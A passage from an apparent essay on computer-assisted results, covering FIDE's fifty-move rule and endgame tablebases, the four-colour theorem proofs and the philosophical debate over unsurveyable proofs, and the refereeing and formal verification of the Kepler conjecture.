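The third premise concerns how easily arbiters can apply the rule, and FIDE's lists were hard to apply. A pawn had to be on a particular rank in one ending and, in some versions, behind a particular line of squares in another. Golubenko reports disputes after 1984 over whether the allowance covered "similar endgames". In the Belgrade game, for example, the ending was rook and bishop against rook and pawn until Nikolić captured Arsović's pawn on move 167. That ending was not on any version of the list, and Golubenko argues that the fifty-move limit applied. The last pawn move was on move 111, so a player could have claimed a draw after move 161.

 

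With one limit for all positions, arbiters don't have to decide which count applies, but counting can still go wrong. At the World Rapid Championship in Almaty in 2022, a player ran out of time and the arbiter recorded a loss. When officials reconstructed the moves, they found that the game had reached the automatic 75-move draw one move earlier. They had already published the next round's pairings, so the corrected result counted only for the round after that. Hashemi, who was an official at the event, reports that FIDE's Arbiters Commission then decided that a game is a draw once the players pass the 75th move, whatever happens afterward.

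### Games must end

A limit of 100 moves also ends games, so the fourth premise supports having a limit but does not show that it should be fifty. The premise also counts against the exceptions, because FIDE granted extra moves to whole endings, most of which contain many drawn positions as well as won ones. The Belgrade ending was a theoretical draw when it began on move 167. Haworth finds that Arsović's mistakes later gave Nikolić six chances to win, all of which he missed. Five came after move 217, when a fifty-move limit would have let Arsović claim a draw. The rule was supposed to stop players from waiting for mistakes in drawn positions, but the exception gave Nikolić another fifty moves to do so, and the game took more than twenty hours.

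The rule also applies in positions that no tablebase covers. Winter mentions a game from the Australian championship of 1958–59 that ended under the rule on move 78 with all sixteen pawns still on the board.

Until 2014, however, the rule could not guarantee that a game would end, because a player had to claim the draw and the arbiter could not intervene if neither did. FIDE's *Laws of Chess* (2014), adopted at its congress in Tallinn, made the draw automatic after 75 moves, the same number that had given attackers extra time in 1989.

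The automatic draw limits how long a game can last. The sixteen pawns can make at most six moves each, or 96 in all, and the players can make at most 30 captures. For every pawn to promote, at least eight of the pawn moves must also be captures, which leaves 96 + 30 − 8 = 118 moves that reset the count. With up to 75 moves for each reset, a game can last roughly 8,850 moves.

### When a win counts as a draw

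Critics object to a single limit mainly because it turns some forced wins into draws. Haworth argues that denying players these wins "foreshortens the domain of chess itself". Golubenko asks what logic there was in restoring the limit just as computers were finding more positions where a win takes longer than the limit allows.

The objection is strongest for positions that need more than fifty moves even with perfect play, but the cases that attract attention are usually different. At the World Rapid Championship in 2024, Hikaru Nakamura was one move from mating Alexander Donchenko when Donchenko claimed a draw, exactly fifty moves after the last capture or pawn move. In Moscow in 2008, Nguyễn Ngọc Trường Sơn had rook and bishop against Maxime Vachier-Lagrave's rook. The position was drawn for about forty moves until Vachier-Lagrave made a mistake. Nguyễn then found the win but ran out of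 moves. The 75-move clause would have given him enough moves to finish, but it would also have required Vachier-Lagrave to defend a drawn position for another 25 moves if he had not made the mistake.

FIDE therefore had to choose which injustice to accept. Nothing in its conduct suggests that it doubted the computations. It had written Thompson's results into its laws, and by Haworth's account it abandoned the exceptions because of Stiller's. The fifty-move rule also served to end games, a purpose Golubenko's question leaves out by assuming that the limit rested on the belief that fifty moves are always enough. Hashemi describes the arbiters' priority this way: "The game needs a result in a definite expected time!" The discoveries showed how much longer games would have to last if FIDE tried to protect every win.

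### The same positions under other rules

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) does not apply the fifty-move rule when seven or fewer pieces remain, and its players can then claim a win or a draw by citing a tablebase. A position with two bishops against a knight that takes 66 moves to win is therefore a win in an ICCF game, but in a FIDE tournament the defender can claim a draw.

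This difference makes sense given how each body's players compete. Correspondence players have days for each move, so playing out a 66-move win could take a very long time. A tablebase claim ends the game at once with the correct result. Over the board, players have to find the moves themselves, and awarding a win from a tablebase would credit them with play they might not be capable of.

Composed studies, in which an author sets a position and the solver must find a win or draw, raise neither problem. According to Gletsos, the Rules Commission left FIDE's commission for chess composition free to disregard the limit. In a position that Roycroft published in 1986 under the title "Adjudicate This!!", White promotes a pawn to a knight, leaving a knight against two bishops. Black then needs 57 moves to win the knight, so applying the limit turns a Black win into a draw.

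Computer tournaments could easily do without the rule, since programs do not get tired and can consult endgame tables. Haworth raised the possibility before the 2003 world computer championship and said programmers should have reasonable notice of any change. But in the forum discussion *FIDE's new rules for chess*, after the 2014 revision, the programmers' representative of the International Computer Games Association thought most computer tournaments still ended games at fifty moves. Engine authors have mostly adapted their programs to the rule.

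### Cursed wins and tables that include the limit

Players call a position a cursed win if one side can force mate, but not before the other can claim a draw under the fifty-move rule. For the defender it is a blessed loss. A table that records results both with and without the rule needs five labels instead of three: win, cursed win, draw, blessed loss and loss.

Checking whether the next capture or pawn move is more than fifty moves away does not find every cursed win, because a later one may take too long. Haworth gives a position with queen and two bishops against a knight in which White can mate in four moves. White can also sacrifice the queen on the first move, which forces Black's king to capture it and resets the count. A program that always takes the shortest route to a reset will choose the sacrifice. The two bishops then need 52 moves to capture the knight or give mate, so Black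 can claim a draw.

The measure that Bourzutschky and colleagues call DTZ50 avoids this mistake by building the limit into the calculation. When the count has just returned to zero, a position is a win under the rule if the attacker can force, within fifty moves, mate or a capture or pawn move that leads to another such win. The program therefore works backward only from mates and from captures and pawn moves that preserve the win. Positions that it cannot reach within fifty moves are draws. In the example, the queen sacrifice leads to a draw, so the program rejects it.

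During a game, the program must also compare the depth with the number of moves left before the opponent can claim a draw. A position with a depth of 30 is a win when the count is at zero, but not when only 25 moves remain. Bourzutschky and colleagues find that the safe route is slower than the shortest one in 0.34 percent of positions. A program that minimizes DTZ50 wins every position that the rule allows it to win, even against perfect defense.

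The effect of the limit varies between endings. It hardly changes two rooks against rook and bishop, but it eliminates most of the wins with two bishops against two knights. The side with the bishops usually wins by capturing one knight, but many of the resulting positions with two bishops against one knight take too long to win.

DTZ50 does not show how far a cursed win exceeds the limit, and it would be useless if FIDE changed the limit. Haworth's alternative, the smallest limit under which a position is a win, works for any limit. It proved harder to compute, and the formulas and algorithms he published for it in 2000 were wrong. He corrected them the following year.

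Programmers can take account of the fifty-move rule and still keep the original results. Bourzutschky and colleagues store the ordinary depth to a reset in one set of files and the differences made by the fifty-move limit in another. For the pawnless endings they had completed, the first set takes up 56.17 percent as much space as the corresponding depth-to-mate tables, and the two sets together take up 57.28 percent. With both sets, a program can look up whether a position is a win in principle and whether it is still a win under FIDE's rule.

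## Must a proof be readable by a person? The four-colour theorem

FIDE could write Ken Thompson's results into its laws without anyone reading his tables through, but mathematicians have traditionally expected that a person can follow a proof from beginning to end. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof of the four-colour theorem that nobody could check this way, because a computer had done a large part of the work.

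The four-colour theorem states that any flat map can be coloured with at most four colours so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point may have the same colour. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 after colouring a map of the English counties.

There are infinitely many maps, so a computer cannot try them all. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, explains how mathematicians reduced the problem to a finite one. If some maps needed a fifth color, one of them would have the fewest countries, and four colors would suffice for every smaller map. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each meeting point. Mathematicians then had to find an unavoidable set, which is a list of configurations of countries at least one of which appears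 in every such map. They also had to show that each configuration is reducible, meaning that any four-coloring of the rest of the map can be extended to it, if necessary after some recoloring. A smallest counterexample could not contain a reducible configuration, because four colors would suffice for the rest of the map and therefore for the whole. But it would have to contain a configuration on the list, so it cannot exist.

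### Kempe's proof of 1879

A country with four neighbors is a simple reducible configuration. To show this, a mathematician removes the country, colors the remaining map with four colors, and then tries to put the country back. If its neighbors use only three colors, it can take the fourth. Otherwise the neighbors are, in order, red, blue, green and yellow.

The red neighbor's chain contains every red or green country that can be reached from it without crossing another color. If this chain does not include the green neighbor, swapping red and green throughout the chain turns the red neighbor green and frees red for the missing country. If the chain does include the green neighbor, it forms a closed loop with the missing country that separates the blue neighbor from the yellow one. A chain of blue and yellow countries starting at the blue neighbor therefore cannot reach the yellow neighbor,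 so swapping the two colors in that chain turns the blue neighbor yellow and frees blue.

Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied under the mathematician Arthur Cayley, published this method in 1879 as part of a proof of the whole theorem. His unavoidable set consisted of single countries with two, three, four or five sides. The computer scientist Georges Gonthier derives in *Formal Proof* (2008) that the countries of a map average 6 − 12/F sides, where F is the number of countries. At least one country must therefore have fewer than six sides, which makes the set unavoidable.

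In 1890, Percy Heawood pointed out that Kempe's treatment of the pentagon was wrong. The pentagon's five neighbors can use all four colors, and Kempe freed one for the pentagon by swapping colors in two chains. Either swap is valid by itself, but the first can break up the chain that the second depends on, and two neighboring countries may then end up with the same color.

Mathematicians had accepted the flawed proof for eleven years, although it was short and anyone could read it. Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math* describes a second human proof that was also accepted for eleven years. People can find mistakes in a proof they can read, but they may not do so.

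### From four configurations to 1,482

A correct proof has to replace the pentagon with larger configurations. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a cluster of four pentagons, now called the Birkhoff diamond, is reducible. The ring of six countries around it can be colored in 31 ways, not counting renamings of the colors. Sixteen of these colorings extend directly to the diamond, and the other fifteen do after swaps like those above.

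A person can check 31 colorings, but a ring of fourteen countries has 199,291. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working full time would need about five years to check by hand the computer's output for one of their harder configurations.

Mathematicians use discharging, a method Heinrich Heesch invented, to show that a set is unavoidable. Each country with k sides is given a charge of 6 − k. Euler's formula makes the total charge 12 for every map. Suppose a map has no country with fewer than five sides and no pentagon next to another pentagon or a hexagon. Each pentagon then passes a fifth of its charge to each of its neighbors, all of which have at least seven sides. This leaves the pentagons and hexagons with zero charge. A seven-sided country starts at −1, so it would need at least six pentagons among its neighbors to become positive, and two of those would have to be adjacent. Larger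 countries also stay negative. No country has a positive charge, so the total cannot be 12. Every map whose countries all have at least five sides must therefore contain a pentagon next to another pentagon or a hexagon.

This example uses a single rule for moving charge, whereas Appel and Haken needed 487. They examined about 10,000 neighborhoods by hand and used about 1,200 hours of computer time to test some 2,000 configurations for reducibility. If a configuration took too long to test, they replaced it with others. Their preprint listed 1,936 configurations, which they cut to 1,482 for publication.

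Later proofs used the same strategy. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler one in 1997, and *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 2014) gives further details and the original programs. Gonthier turned their approach into a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (John Steinberger, 2009) uses only configurations that color swaps can handle without the extra modifications earlier proofs had allowed. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a much larger set.

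| Proof | Configurations | Who or what showed that the set is unavoidable | Who or what showed that each configuration is reducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe, 1879 | 4 | Kempe | Kempe, wrongly for the pentagon |
| Appel and Haken, 1976 | 1,482 | the authors, by hand | computer |
| Robertson and colleagues, 1997 | 633 | computer | computer |
| Gonthier, 2005 | the same 633 | Coq | Coq |
| Steinberger, 2009 | 2,822 | computer | computer |
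| Inoue and colleagues, 2026 | more than 8,200 | computer | computer |

Published counts differ slightly. Steinberger gives 1,476 for Appel and Haken's set, and Wilson prints 2,832 for Steinberger's.

### What the referees checked

Appel and Haken submitted their paper to the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics*, mainly so that they could suggest suitable referees. Jean Mayer, in France, refereed the discharging argument. Appel spent much of a sabbatical in Montpellier going through it with him step by step.

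Frank Allaire refereed the reducibility part. He had been within months of completing his own proof, and Haken thought Allaire's methods for testing reducibility were much better than the ones he and Appel had used. Allaire was therefore well placed to judge the computations without just trusting their programs. The paper appeared in December 1977, with another 450 pages of diagrams and explanations on microfiche.

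Appel's and Haken's families had already done some of the checking. Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typos. She corrected all but fifty herself, and repairing the rest took five days. Haken took this as a sign that the proof was stable, since he and Appel could easily replace a configuration that turned out not to be reducible. That is a good reason to expect that a mistake could be repaired, but it does not show that the printed version had none. Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, later found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct.

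Robertson and his coauthors tried to work through the original proof but gave up after a week. They were less worried about the computer than about the discharging, which had been done by hand, was very complicated, and had never been independently checked in full. They therefore used a computer for both parts of their own proof.

### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting Appel and Haken's work meant accepting a new concept of proof. His argument has roughly these steps:

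1. A proof is convincing, surveyable and formalizable. It persuades rational mathematicians, a person can read it through and check it, and someone could in principle turn it into a formal proof.
2. Nobody can survey Appel and Haken's argument, because it depends on a computation that is too long to follow.
3. So either the argument is not a proof, or a proof need not be surveyable.
4. Mathematicians accept the argument as a proof.
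5. They have therefore changed the concept of proof, which now admits the result of an experiment, namely running a program on a machine.

Tymoczko granted that the argument was convincing and probably formalizable. But he argued that mathematicians believed a formal proof existed because the computer had succeeded, so formalizability could not make up for the fact that no person had surveyed the proof. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote his conclusion that mathematicians can know the theorem "only a posteriori", through experience, with the uncertainty that comes from relying on instruments.

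An earlier episode suggests why he thought of experiments. In September 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer center at Brookhaven National Laboratory, found that the theorem would follow if one particular configuration was reducible by color swaps alone. Heesch recognized this configuration, the "horseshoe", from his own list of configurations reducible in this way. Shimamoto asked for a recheck anyway, and rumors of a proof spread before it was complete. After 26 hours of computing, the recheck showed that the horseshoe was not reducible by color swaps alone.

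The mathematicians had to wait to learn whether the horseshoe was reducible, much as physicists wait for a measurement, although the answer, unlike a measurement, could not have turned out differently. Secco and Pereira (2017) examine how a distinction between proofs and experiments that goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein entered the debate, and argue that the distinction dissolves some of the supposed problems.

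*When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023) also denies that mathematics has become empirical. It points out that the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved at the time, and that nobody accepted the extensive calculations supporting it as a proof. Those calculations covered only some of infinitely many cases, whereas Appel and Haken reduced the four-colour theorem to a finite list and checked everything on it.

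Swart (1980), who had worked on the problem with Allaire, replied that all mathematical truths are a priori, however people arrive at them. This does not quite answer Tymoczko's claim, which was about how people know the theorem. Swart also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem, which mathematicians have not adopted.

### Replies from Teller and from Detlefsen and Luker

In his 1980 reply, Paul Teller rejected the idea that a proof must by definition be surveyable. He argued that mathematicians need to survey a proof to check it, but that an argument can be a proof even if no one can survey it. On this view, Appel and Haken found a new way of checking a proof without changing the concept of proof. This blocks Tymoczko's inference that the concept had changed, but it does not remove his worry about knowledge, because anyone who accepts the theorem still depends on a machine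 having worked correctly.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker addressed that worry in the same year, arguing that ordinary proofs already contain evidence of the kind Tymoczko called empirical. Someone who relies on a calculation has to believe that the method is sound, that the instructions implement it correctly, that the person or machine followed them, and that the reported result is the one obtained. The same is true of a person multiplying two six-digit numbers on paper. If such beliefs make the four-color theorem empirical, much older mathematics is empirical too, and Appel and Haken did not introduce a new kind of evidence.

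The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, is a test case for these replies. Its original proof fills roughly ten thousand pages, in several hundred articles by about a hundred authors, and probably nobody has read them all. If surveyability requires one person to check the entire proof, mathematicians gave up that requirement for a proof that made little use of computers.

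Tymoczko's defenders could say that mathematicians survey such a proof collectively, since somebody can read each article, whereas nobody read the computer's work on a configuration with a ring of fourteen. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. Checking a hard configuration by hand would take five years, so a large enough team could in principle have divided up the reducibility tests as well.

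Collective reading also did not ensure that the classification of finite simple groups was complete. Specialists announced in the early 1980s that it was finished, although the part on "quasithin" groups depended on an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than a thousand pages.

A formal proof of the whole classification would be much harder than Gonthier's earlier projects. He and his collaborators formalized the odd order theorem, whose original proof took 254 pages and was an important step toward the classification. Davenport and colleagues report that Gonthier said he had worked mainly from two books that simplified and clarified the original argument, and that nobody had yet done the same for the full classification. Mathematicians nevertheless use the classification as a theorem. Teller's view accounts for this more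 easily than Tymoczko's, because it allows mathematicians to differ over how well they have checked a proof without changing what they mean by "proof".

### Relying on colleagues and relying on machines

Most mathematicians who use the classification have read little of its proof and rely on the specialists. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that research depends on this kind of trust, because experts routinely build on results they have not checked and may not be competent to check. He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or some things are known only by a group.

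If mathematicians can learn a theorem from a reliable colleague, it seems they can also learn one from a reliable machine. Tymoczko had imagined mathematicians on Mars who revere a genius named Simon and begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification when his proofs are too long for them to read. He thought that appeals to Simon and to a computer have the same form, and that both depart from traditional proof. Hardwig's account suggests that mathematicians were already making such appeals to each other.

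Tyler Burge developed the comparison in his 1998 paper "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds". He had argued earlier that people are entitled to accept what others present as true, provided that they understand it and have no stronger reason for doubt. They have to hear or read the words, but Burge does not count this perception as part of their justification. He compares its role to that of memory, which keeps the early steps of a long proof available without becoming one of its premises. He extends the entitlement to what computers present, treating them as resources for reasoning that need not have minds. Burge therefore disagrees with Tymoczko and holds that a person can know a theorem a priori from a computer proof, although evidence of a faulty program would undermine that knowledge.

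But a colleague can answer questions and take responsibility for a claim, which the computers that tested the configurations could not do. When Mayer doubted a step, he could ask Appel about it. Appel had to explain the step or change it, and his reputation would suffer if it was wrong. If people are right to believe a colleague because the colleague vouches for the claim, then a computer's output is not testimony. It is more like a thermometer reading, which fits Tymoczko's talk of instruments and experiments.

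One reply is that people still vouch for a computer-assisted proof. Appel, Haken and their collaborator John Koch signed the reducibility paper, and Haken corrected the mistake that Schmidt found. A skeptic looking for errors can also do more than question an author, such as reading the program's code, trying other inputs or writing a second program. Robertson and colleagues state that they gave no proof of two lemmas and only asserted that they had verified them by computer. They supplied the programs and data, which let others test that assertion.

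This seems a good answer about reliability, but it leaves out another reason for questioning colleagues. A colleague who is asked why a lemma is true may offer an idea that helps with other problems. A program that checks cases, like an endgame tablebase, gives results without explaining why they hold.

Inoue and colleagues asked Google's AI model Gemini to check the algorithms and code for their 2026 proof. A user can question Gemini about a step but cannot hold it responsible for the answer. Inoue and colleagues note that using Gemini does not guarantee correctness, and they still intend people to read and verify the proof.

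### What changed opinion

Haken presented the proof to a packed lecture hall in Toronto in August 1976. The audience gave what one report called "polite applause", and many mathematicians said they were uneasy about the computer's role. Others accepted the proof more quickly, including the graph theorist Bill Tutte, who endorsed it almost at once even though he had written two years earlier that the method seemed very unlikely to work.

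The head of one mathematics department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He complained that they had solved the problem by "totally inappropriate means", and that no first-rate mathematician would now look for a decent proof because it would not be the first. This complaint makes sense only if mathematicians already regarded the problem as solved. In his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", the topologist William Thurston argued that the wider controversy reflected a desire to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

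Some mathematicians find it hard to separate believing a proof from understanding it. Szpiro (2006), in *Proving the Proof*, quotes the algebraic geometer Pierre Deligne: "I believe in a proof if I understand it." The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since raised the separate question of whether a prize committee should apply a similar standard.

Mathematicians also became used to computers. Appel told UNH Magazine that most graduate students in the 1980s had had some contact with computers as children, and that later students would be puzzled to hear that anyone had been angry about using one in a proof.

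Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that mathematicians immediately accepted the improved 1997 version of the proof. It had 32 discharging rules instead of 487, and anyone could verify all its steps on a home computer within a few hours.

Gonthier still saw a weakness, because running a program again with the same input does not detect the most common source of "computer" errors, mistakes by the programmer. *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* lists two ways the 1976 proof could fail: an error in the mathematical reasoning, or a fault in the computers' hardware or firmware. Programming mistakes do not fit neatly under either heading, since a programmer can code sound mathematics incorrectly on a machine that works perfectly.

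### What the formal proof settled

In 2000 Gonthier and his colleagues formally proved that part of the 1997 code was correct. They then had to determine whether they had proved the right statement about the code, so they formalized the entire theorem. Gonthier says they finished in 2005, while Wilson dates the result to September 2004 and says the proof is about sixty thousand lines long.

Gonthier defined a procedure for testing configurations inside Coq and proved that whenever it returns "true", the configuration is reducible. Coq then ran the procedure on each of the 633 configurations, so Gonthier did not have to write out every reducibility test in the formal proof. A configuration that involves 20 million cases by his count needs only a two-line proof, because Coq does the calculation as it checks those lines.

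The computation turned out to be the easiest part to formalize, taking a few months of part-time effort. Formalizing the underlying graph theory, where mathematicians often rely on pictures, took a few years. The project also led to new mathematics, including what Gonthier believes is a new combinatorial definition of planarity.

A skeptic no longer has to read the whole proof or the 1997 programs, but does have to trust Coq and check that the formal statement means what it should. Gonthier's first version was about abstract structures called hypermaps, and understanding it required about 5,000 lines of definitions and combinatorics. He therefore added a proof for maps on the ordinary plane, whose statement depends on about 40 lines of topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers, which is short enough for a person to read. The formal proof partly resolves Tymoczko's worry, because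 people need to survey only the statement and the system that checks the proof.

Formalizing the simplified proof made it more certain but did not explain why four colors are enough. The mathematician Ian Stewart had complained that the answer appears in Appel and Haken's proof as "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because nothing in it shows why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations should exist. In 1998 Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, called the result "not yet fully understood", even though he had helped simplify the proof.

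A readable proof would probably need a new approach. In the 1960s Edward Moore constructed a map that contains no reducible configuration with a ring of eleven or fewer countries. Every unavoidable set of reducible configurations must therefore include one with a ring of at least twelve, and a ring of twelve has 22,144 colorings. Carsten Thomassen, a coauthor of the 2026 proof, told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof without a computer and will never stop thinking about it.

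His own proof relies on computers even more than its predecessors did, but it also shows something new about maps. Earlier proofs guaranteed one place where a map could be simplified, whereas this one guarantees a number of separate places that grows in proportion to the map's size. As a result, the time needed to color a map with n countries grows roughly as n log n instead of n². The proof has to cover more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighborhoods, but he and his coauthors found a way to group them so that a 256-core machine can handle them in a couple of hours.

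Inoue and colleagues did not produce a formal proof. They explain that the calculation is so large that it needs an efficient language such as C++, and that a proof assistant would first need an accepted formal account of that language and its libraries. They want people to read everything except the execution of the programs. FOCS, a major conference in theoretical computer science, accepted a preliminary version of the paper for its 2026 meeting without a formal proof.

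## What referees can certify: the Kepler conjecture

Appel and Haken published their proof the year after they announced it. Thomas Hales and his former student Samuel Ferguson announced a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 1998, but the full version did not appear until 2006. By then, twelve referees had given up on checking all of it.

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That share is π/√18, or about 74 percent. Johannes Kepler made the claim in 1611, in a booklet about snowflakes.

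### From infinitely many balls to a finite list

In his introduction to *The Kepler Conjecture* (Hales and Ferguson, 2011), Jeffrey Lagarias explains why the problem is hard. A packing contains infinitely many balls, so a proof has to replace it with something finite. A ball can fill more than 74 percent of the region of space that lies closer to its center than to any other, so the natural approach of proving that limit for each ball separately fails. For example, twelve balls can surround another so that its region is a regular dodecahedron, of which the ball fills about 75.5 percent.

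Regular dodecahedra cannot fill space without gaps, so looser packing nearby has to make up for the excess density. A proof therefore needs a rule for sharing empty space between neighboring balls. In 1953, László Fejes Tóth proposed a rule that would turn the conjecture into an optimization problem with finitely many variables, and he later suggested that computers might solve it.

Hales and Ferguson used a different rule. They gave each arrangement of a ball and its neighbors a score, and showed that the conjecture follows if no arrangement scores higher than those in the orange pile. They then ruled out higher scores in three steps:

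1. They represented each possible counterexample as a planar graph, a network drawn without crossings whose points stand for the neighboring balls. They proved that the graph must satisfy a list of restrictions, and called graphs that do so "tame".
2. A program searched for every tame graph and produced a list of 5,128.
3. For each graph, they replaced the complicated conditions on distances and angles with looser linear ones. A computer can find the highest score that linear conditions allow. Every real arrangement also meets the looser conditions, so if that maximum is too low, the graph cannot come from a counterexample.

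According to Hales's *An overview of the Kepler conjecture*, general methods of this kind left fewer than 100 graphs, which he and Ferguson eliminated one at a time. They ran about 100,000 linear programs in all.

The proof also relies on about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, most with up to six variables because six edge lengths determine a tetrahedron. Hales and Ferguson proved these with interval arithmetic, in which a program calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the method with the function x − arctan x for x between 1 and 2. Suppose the program must show that this function is always positive on that range. There, arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so the difference lies between −0.11 and 1.22 and could still be negative. If the program cuts the range at 1.5, it gets 0.01 to 0.72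 for the lower half and 0.39 to 1.02 for the upper half. Both results are entirely positive, which proves the inequality. The program rounds every range outward so that rounding errors cannot make a false inequality look true.

### Twelve referees and three gigabytes

Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, invited Hales to submit the proof. *Welcome to the maths lab* (Rachel Thomas, 2004) reports his account of what followed. The editors hoped to build confidence in computer-assisted proofs by verifying this one completely. Most journals use one to three referees, but they appointed twelve, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, the son of László. The panel began work in 1999 and did much of it in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest.

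The referees had 250 pages of mathematics and more than three gigabytes of code and data. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009) describe the programs frankly in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*. Hales had written more than 50,000 lines in several languages, and Ferguson had written 137,000 lines of C, although many were copies of one another. By comparison, the program for the 1997 proof of the four-color theorem had fewer than 3,000 lines. Computers of the 1990s could barely manage the calculations, so Hales and Ferguson had optimized the code heavily, often without comments explaining how. Hales had labeled each calculation, but searching the project's website for some of the labels returned nothing.

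The referees had to decide whether the programs did what the proof required, which they could not have done just by running them again. They tested the results for consistency, reconstructed the reasoning behind the steps, and studied the logic of the code. Every specific assertion they examined turned out to be essentially correct. But Hales, Harrison and colleagues write that the referees gave only "a passing glance" to the Java program that listed the tame graphs, which was more than 2,000 lines long.

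After about four years, Fejes Tóth reported that the panel was 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not certify it. The figure was the referees' judgment, not the result of a calculation. Successful spot checks are weak evidence for a proof that fails if any one of its parts fails. If one inequality in a thousand were false, referees who tested a hundred at random would find no error about nine times out of ten. The panel's confidence therefore had to come mainly from its understanding of the method.

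MacPherson told a meeting at the Royal Society in 2004, "We failed." He had written to Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify the proof in the future either. He wondered whether a clearer manuscript might have led to a definite answer. He had asked for a rewrite, but Hales and Ferguson did not want to spend another year on it.

The editors first planned to publish the paper with a note warning that referees might be unable to check such proofs in full. Hales was unhappy with this. According to Techdirt's *Do You Trust Computer Mathematicians?* (2004), a summary of a newspaper report, the editors did not want to imply that an incomplete review made the proof less valid. They decided to split the publication. The *Annals* printed an abridged version in 2005, and *Discrete & Computational Geometry* printed the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after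 Hales and Ferguson submitted it.

### How the *Annals* changed its rule

The *Annals* decided in about 1994 to consider computer-assisted proofs. According to Rachel Thomas, its policy was to have teams of referees check the computer sections thoroughly, which had worked for earlier papers, though slowly. After the Kepler review, the editors stopped expecting such thorough checks and would instead treat the computer part more like an experiment, which referees accept if it meets certain standards and passes consistency checks.

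The present rule is in the Annals of Mathematics' *Statement by the Editors on Computer-Assisted Proofs*. The editors will consider such proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems. They divide each proof into two parts:

- **The human part** reduces the original problem to one that a computer can handle. Referees check it for correctness in the traditional way.
- **The computer part** "may not be checked line-by-line". Referees examine how the authors have eliminated or minimized possible errors.

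The editors' examples of suitable precautions include interval arithmetic to eliminate rounding errors, clear code and consistency checks to reduce programming errors, and repeated calculations to reduce the risk of machine error. They want the code to be "surveyable", meaning that anyone interested can easily confirm that it does essentially what the authors say. The journal prints the human part and keeps the code, its documentation and the output, all of which the authors must supply, on its website. In 2004 the plan had been to send the computer part to another journal.

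Tymoczko had applied that word to proofs, but the editors apply it to the program, so nobody has to follow the calculation. Tymoczko would have recognized their comparison with experiments, but they adopted it as a practical rule for referees and did not have to agree with him about what a proof is.

Hales and Ferguson's proof would have only partly met this standard. They used interval arithmetic, and each wrote separate programs for the inequalities so that they could compare results. But even a determined reader could not always find the code, so it was hardly surveyable.

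The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs*, which its council approved in January 2017, leave more to the people involved. The society wants authors to give enough detail for experts to validate a proof, and independent researchers to be able to examine all relevant calculations. It recommends complete descriptions of algorithms and access to software. It says source code may be important when authors wrote their own programs, and asks them to consider where the code will be stored long term. Otherwise each research community sets its own standards.

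Unlike the *Annals* editors, the society does not reserve computer-assisted proofs for exceptional theorems. Despite their title, its guidelines do not specify how much a referee must check. They require only that the calculations can be examined, so an author could follow them and still have a paper whose calculations nobody had examined. The 2017 text was still on the society's website in May 2024. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, from June 2026, adds the principle that a reader should not need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument. That would exclude some of the closed software that worried Poonen.

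### Flyspeck

In January 2003, before the *Annals* had finished its review, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Hales (2022) admits in *The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that he started it out of frustration and "in an effort to bypass the referees". He expected it to take about twenty years of work in total. It took about that much, divided among groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi, and was complete in 2014.

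They proved that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a spherical container of radius r holds at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the balls' centers. Each ball has 1/r³ of the container's volume, so dividing the bound by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r. The c/r term allows for balls at the edge and shrinks to zero as the container grows.

Most of the work was in HOL Light, but the list of tame graphs was in another proof assistant, Isabelle. Hales also rewrote the proof around a simpler way to divide up space, which Christian Marchal found in 2007. This shortened the text but made the calculations longer.

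| Part of the proof | Hales and Ferguson, 1998 | Flyspeck, 2014 | Time to check the formal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | about 250 pages | rewritten, about 300 pages | about 5 hours |
| Tame graphs | 5,128 on the list | 18,762 under a new definition | less than a day |
| Linear programs | about 100,000 | new programs for the new graphs | less than a day |
| Nonlinear inequalities | about 1,000 | a completely different collection | about 5,000 processor-hours |

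The team checked the inequalities on a cloud service in the summer of 2014, and a second run at Radboud University that October gave identical results. The recorded proof of the main statement also passed in HOL Zero, a third proof assistant. But Hales translated the statement about tame graphs from Isabelle into HOL Light by hand, and HOL Light accepted the translation as an assumption. He calls this "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project".

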